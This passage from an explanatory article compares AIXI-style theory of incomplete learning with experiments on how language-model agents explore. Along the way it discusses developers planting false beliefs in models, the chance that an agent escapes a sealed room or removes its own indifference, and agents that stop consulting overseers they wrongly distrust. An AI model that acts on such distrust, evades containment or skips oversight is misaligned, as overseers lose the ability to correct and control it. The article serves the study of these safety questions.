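Designs that rely on indifference or a sealed room don't have this weakness, because the agent has no falsehood to discover. But an indifferent AI may know exactly how to remove its indifference, and a capable agent may find a way to get information out of the room.

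### Trust between models and developers

Wang and colleagues warn that if developers use this technique widely, models may come to expect planted falsehoods and stop believing what developers tell them. That would be a problem if developers one day need a model to believe an honest statement, such as a promise to keep their side of an agreement.

Distrust could also cause the kind of harm the planted belief was meant to prevent. In the hotel example, the confident robot stopped asking Alice for approval once it thought more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers were misleading. A model that discovers one planted falsehood could easily become that suspicious of its overseers. It might then have less reason to consult them, and so fewer chances to learn that they are usually honest.

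Wang and colleagues advise developers who use the technique in a widely available model to tell the model, without necessarily revealing the falsehoods, and to announce it publicly. A supporter compared this to a virology professor who warns students on the first day that the course includes some false information meant to hinder anyone who wants to make a weapon. The students would probably still trust the professor on other subjects.

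The critic was not reassured. Models already know that web pages and users can mislead them, but training by their own developers is closer to direct instruction. A warning that this source is unreliable too might lead them to doubt everything. The supporter hoped to maintain trust separately with models in real use, even if researchers kept misleading models in the laboratory, but conceded that a model in real use may suspect it is in a laboratory, in which case the distrust would carry over.

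The professor's warning works because students can tell virology from other subjects. Disclosing which subject is affected could therefore preserve more trust than a general disclosure, but it would also make the falsehood easier to find. If the false belief is about the model's own situation, naming the subject might be enough to reveal it.

### Whether it is wrong

Wang and colleagues report that current language models, when asked, often express discomfort at the idea of learning false information. It is an open question whether models have preferences, or whether such preferences would matter morally, so the researchers encourage restraint in using the technique outside research.

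The supporter thought that, if models' preferences matter, going against the preferences of a model with many running copies is worse than going against those of a few copies in an experiment. This would justify much of the research but count against planting beliefs in a popular product. The critic objected that people have a duty not to lie and that honesty is a virtue even when the listener would not mind, so this objection did not depend on models' preferences.

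Indifference and sealed rooms avoid this objection because nobody lies to the agent. Designers still decide what the agent will care about, as they do whenever they build an AI.

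## Whether the results apply to real AI agents

Most AI agents of 2026 are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. They differ from AIXI in many ways, and *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges a significant gap between AIXI theory and current practice. The theorems about incomplete learning describe an agent that

1. pursues one fixed objective,
2. holds coherent beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule,
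3. learns mainly from the results of its own actions,
4. has a single life and can't start again, and
5. stands outside its world, which affects it only through observations and rewards.

None of these assumptions fully holds for language models. Some of the differences make incomplete learning less likely, and others make it more likely.

### Objectives and beliefs that shift with the wording

A language model gets a new task with each prompt, and its training may also have taught it to pursue something else, such as a grader's approval. Its behavior can change even when only the wording of a task changes. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, gave slot-machine problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, using two versions of the prompt. Both told the model to maximize its total reward, but one said to do this by pulling the machine with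 the highest chance of success, and the other by finding out which machine that was.

With the first wording, the models often settled early on a poor machine. With the second, they explored more efficiently, and GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when the machines' chances of paying out differed by at least 0.4. A Bayes-optimal agent would have explored equally under both wordings, because the reward was the same. So these early models stopped exploring for some reason other than having worked out that another trial wasn't worthwhile.

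### Learning from what other people did

Unlike AIXI, a language model starts by learning from a large amount of human text, which reports the results of many actions that the model never took. It can learn from this text, rather than by experiment, that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas.

At this stage, the model only predicts the next word of a text, so it gradually corrects its false beliefs through its errors, as Solomonoff induction does. *From AGI to ASI* describes this training as an approximation of universal prediction with limited resources, and suggests that adding explicit planning to the predictor would produce a general agent. Such an agent would learn incompletely only about matters that the text leaves open.

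*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a model's prior knowledge often misstates the rules of its environment. The model may have to try something counterintuitive to discover this, but current agents struggle to depart from the behavior they are most confident in.

Human text is also a poor guide to the agent's own situation. Far fewer people have described what happened when an AI system reported its own fault than what happened when they admitted a mistake to an employer, and some of the accounts about AI are fiction. The false beliefs about overseers that matter most for safety are therefore among those the text is least likely to correct.

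### Inferring danger without trying it

Slot machine examples overstate the need for trials, because the only way to learn about a slot machine is to play it. Other dangers have warning signs. A robot that has never seen lava, but once burned its arm in a campfire, can notice that the lava glows and gives off heat like the campfire. If it is still unsure, it can test the lava by throwing in a twig.

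Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a glowing surface is harmless. Crossing it is worth 10 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is lava, so crossing without a test is worth −798 on average. Throwing a twig onto the surface is worth −0.1, and the twig catches fire if and only if the surface is lava. Throwing the twig and crossing only if it doesn't burn is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 on average. A Bayes-optimal robot therefore runs the test and learns whether the surface is lava without risking itself.

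This argument works only if the robot knows that whatever burns a twig would also burn a robot. When an event has no precedent, the agent has to guess which earlier events resemble it. No safe experiment could show what would happen if the agent blew up the sun, and the same problem arises when an AI system tries to predict how people would treat a system with unprecedented abilities. Inference greatly reduces the number of dangerous trials an agent needs, but the agent must rely on its prior in the remaining cases.

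### Copies and restarts

The theorems about destruction apply poorly to training, because developers train many copies of a model at once and can restart them at will. In the training runs in *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each round consisted of 64 new problems with 50 choices each, and the results of all 64 changed one shared set of parameters. A copy that fell into a trap would lose only the rest of its problem. *From AGI to ASI* speculates that death may do almost no harm to an advanced AI if someone can restore a perfect backup.

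The results apply better once people use the agent for real work, because restarting the agent resets it but doesn't undo its effects on the world. If one copy deletes a hospital's records, they will still be gone when the next copy starts.

Restarts also affect how long false beliefs last. If an agent wrongly concludes during a conversation that a user is incompetent, the belief disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent keeps notes. But a false belief in the shared parameters appears in every copy. If that belief makes every copy avoid an action, running more copies produces no more evidence about the action.

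Small differences between copies change this. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the avoided action, about ten out of 10,000 copies will try it. Developers who collect the results can then correct the belief for all the copies, but if the action is ruinous, about ten copies will already have taken it.

### An agent inside its own world

Like a person playing a video game, AIXI observes its world and acts on it, but nothing in that world can change how AIXI chooses its actions. Real agents lack this protection because they run on computers that people, and sometimes the agents themselves, can alter.

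*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI, which tries to explain its own actions by the same rules as its observations. A hypothesis in joint AIXI gains probability by predicting the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards, whereas ordinary AIXI counts only observations and rewards.

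As a result, a false fear can grow without any new evidence about the feared action. Their formula implies the following example, which they do not give. Under one hypothesis, a valve is deadly and the agent will avoid it with probability 0.9 at each step. Under another, the valve is harmless and the agent will avoid it with probability 0.5. Each time the agent avoids the valve, the odds of the deadly hypothesis rise by a factor of 1.8. After ten steps they are about 357 times as high, though the agent has observed nothing about the valve. In ordinary AIXI, the odds would not have changed.

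Wyeth and Hutter prove that the prior behind joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of choices, the probability the prior assigns to the next reward matching the next choice does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this world easily. However, no program can generate these sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so it is unknown whether it would fail when choosing its own actions. Rescaling the prior's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works for random worlds but leave the question open.

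They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself. It can therefore predict its own behavior, and a program that acts partly at random can approximate it more and more closely given enough time. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

This matters because both readings of incomplete learning rely on the theorem that an agent learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. If the theorem doesn't hold, an agent could stay wrong even about the results of things it does every day.

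### Choosing between two partners

The theorems thus do not show what language models will do, so researchers have to test the models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass each arithmetic question to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds each.

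All three models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds. In many runs they chose the better partner almost every time, and in many others almost never. The researchers compared them with UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average result and increases the bonus while the option goes unused. UCB usually tried both partners and then favored the better one.

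An agent that stays with the worse partner gets, on average, five fewer correct answers in 50 rounds. But the partners are hard to tell apart. Even if an agent gave each of them 25 questions, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time, so even a perfectly rational agent would end up with the worse partner in some runs. It is harder to justify how quickly the models commit, since trying the other partner once more would lower their expected score very little when more than 40 rounds remain.

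In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues told models to balance trying new partners against using good ones. These models often did worse than ones that picked partners at random. They did substantially better when an algorithm similar to UCB chose the partners for them.

### Training that makes models greedier

Chen and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to explore. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on problems with five slot machines. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations, and others learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested each model in 64 runs of 300 steps and counted how often it abandoned the best machine, meaning that it never chose that machine again. These are some of the results for the larger model:

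| Learner | Average reward | Steps spent on the best machine | Runs in which it had abandoned the best machine by step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always choosing the best average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The trained model earned more on average than the untrained one, and slightly more than its teacher, but it gave up on the best machine more often than either. Models trained with the other methods gave up on it in 4.7 to 6.2 per cent of runs. These percentages represent only three to six runs out of 64, so the differences between the methods and UCB could easily be due to chance.

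The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. In 98 per cent of its explanations, the model rewarded for copying UCB used an altered formula, in which a machine's bonus depends only on how often the model has played that machine. In UCB, the bonus for a machine tried only twice rises from about 0.70 at step 50 to 0.84 at step 300, so the agent eventually tries it again. In the altered formula, with the same constant, the bonus stays at 0.37. The model may therefore never return to a machine that gave poor results at first, like a person affected by the hot stove effect.

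*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to complete tasks made it explore less. Agents had up to 100 steps to explore three environments with no task to complete, and their coverage was the share of listed checkpoints they reached. The training reduced Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent.

### Labels that discourage a second look

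Language models also bring expectations about words to a problem. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, each option gave the same reward every time, so a single trial revealed its value. The researchers changed only the options' names, which were random strings, helpful labels ("Highest" for the best option and "Lowest" for the worst) or misleading labels that swapped those two.

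They measured each model's loss on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the task was to recommend clothes, the results were as follows:

| Model | Random strings | Helpful rank labels | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

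UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15. OLMo chose the worst option every time when that option was labeled "Highest". It received a reward of 25 at each step and never learned that the option labeled "Lowest" gave a reward of 75.

The label "Highest" is a reason to expect that option to be the best, but a rational agent would skip the test only if it were very sure of the label. Suppose nine turns remain and another option pays either 75 or 0. Testing it once is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of 75 is above 1 in 19. The models were therefore either extremely confident in the labels or not making this comparison.

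The labels usually had little effect on Gemini's choices. But when they described real clothes, so that general knowledge suggested which would suit the user, its loss was 0.07 if that suggestion was right and 0.56 if it was wrong. Austin and colleagues suggest that even Gemini may rely more on its expectations as tasks become more complex. They ran each condition only ten times, so small differences mean little.

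The models also explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, even when the gaps between the options were the same. This could be rational if rewards are usually positive in the text the models learned from. Models tried more options when they were both warned that names may be misleading and told to explore. The effect on their losses varied widely, and losses often increased when the names were helpful.

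### Settling is not the same as being wrong

Researchers can also look for early commitment inside a model. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer each of 100 questions ten times by searching for documents. They compared the model's internal activity at the fourth step across the ten runs for each question. Runs varied less in length when this activity was more similar, with a correlation of −0.35. Two other models showed the same pattern on these questions, and Llama showed it more strongly on another set.

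Several of their results count against reading this as a sign of harmful commitment:

- On the hard questions, the correlation almost disappeared, at −0.02.
- Runs that found similar documents had similar internal activity and similar lengths. Once the researchers accounted for the full text of the documents, little of the correlation remained.
- Questions that the model consistently got right and questions that it consistently got wrong had similar levels of internal agreement.
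- An instruction to commit to a strategy made runs 28 per cent less variable than a neutral instruction of the same length, but did not make the answers significantly more or less accurate.

Mehta and Datta never observed a run in which the agent rejected evidence against its first idea. They conclude that their measure can detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it did so too soon. Ten runs can agree because the model has stopped considering alternatives, or because the question is easy.

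### Whether the strongest models still do this

Several 2026 studies found that some of the best models at the time committed to an approach too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models settled on poor solutions and did worse than simple algorithms that alternate between exploring and using what they know. In 38 of the 47 Gemini 3 Pro Preview failures examined for *OdysseyArena* (2026), the model had settled on an inferior strategy without systematically testing others. But this doesn't show how often the model settles too early, because the sample included only failures.

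Newer models do far better on at least one test that requires exploration. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in December with similar software.

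*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) stresses how much the result depends on this software, known as a harness, and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publication. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that memory also helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of what looks like a refusal to explore is therefore forgetting, because an agent that can't remember what it has tried can't plan useful experiments.

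These games don't settle whether the strongest models ever stop exploring too soon. A player who stops before finding the goal fails the level, so the mistake is obvious. In ordinary work, an agent may find a method that is good enough and never learn that a better one existed. The experiments with partners, slot machines and labels did not test GPT-6 Astra or any model of similar strength.

### Stopping for a reason or failing to explore

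An agent that stops exploring for a good reason will explore more when information becomes more valuable, for example when it has more rounds left to use what it learns. This is also why the more patient agents in the two-action example experimented longer.

Many language models don't respond this way. The GPT-5 models in *Failing to Explore* benefited little from larger budgets. In *Look Before You Leap*, GPT-4.1 was told only to gather as much information as possible, but it stopped after an average of 25 to 51 of its 100 steps, depending on the environment, and reached 49.3 per cent of the checkpoints. Because it had no reward to protect, stopping early was a failure to explore.

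Adding randomness does not reliably fix poor exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that making a model's word choices more random changed how its behavior looked but not its underlying strategy. Using the same budget better helped more. In *Failing to Explore*, models consistently explored better when researchers split the budget into several independent attempts or had the models periodically summarize their history.

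The trained models in *When Greedy Wins* come closer to having a reason to stop exploring. Their training problems lasted only 50 steps, which left little time to make up the reward lost to a late experiment, and the models got more reward on average by exploring less. Their rare failures resemble those of the Bayes-optimal agent that gives up on an action which later starts to produce rewards. But the model that copied UCB also made frequent arithmetic errors, so it was not calculating the value of each experiment correctly.

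### What each kind of stopping means for safety

The safety argument depends on the agent avoiding an action because it expects a catastrophe. If a model merely fails to explore, any resulting safety is accidental. A model that picks the first adequate option may leave dangerous alternatives untested, but the option it picks may itself be dangerous. An operator can also remove any protection this habit gives by telling the model to explore.

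The danger argument depends less on why an agent doesn't explore. An agent that wrongly thinks its overseers are useless will not consult them, whether it has calculated that asking isn't worthwhile or has never considered asking again. But the cause affects the remedy. Clearer instructions, a better memory or a separate exploration algorithm can help an agent that fails to explore. An agent that has correctly calculated that a test isn't worthwhile given its beliefs needs new evidence from elsewhere, a different prior or a mentor who decides when it must ask.

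### What greater ability changes

Plain failures should become rarer as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5 per cent of the checkpoints in *Look Before You Leap*, far more than GPT-4.1. Exploring before starting a task raised Claude's performance by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0, so Claude also made better use of what it found. A more capable agent can learn more from other people's reports and devise safer tests.

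Ability alone will not remove incomplete learning, however, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and still stops exploring. The false beliefs that remain in a very capable agent will be those it can correct only with evidence that is difficult or dangerous to gather. Such an agent may also have more untried actions open to it. An assistant that can only draft emails has few, while one that runs a power grid has many, and its mistakes do more harm.

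Reliability can also make false beliefs last longer. The untrained model in *When Greedy Wins* never abandoned the best machine, partly because its choices were so scattered that it kept returning to every option. A more consistent agent makes fewer accidental experiments, so it is less likely to discover that an overseer it distrusts is trustworthy. It is also less likely to open a dangerous valve by mistake.
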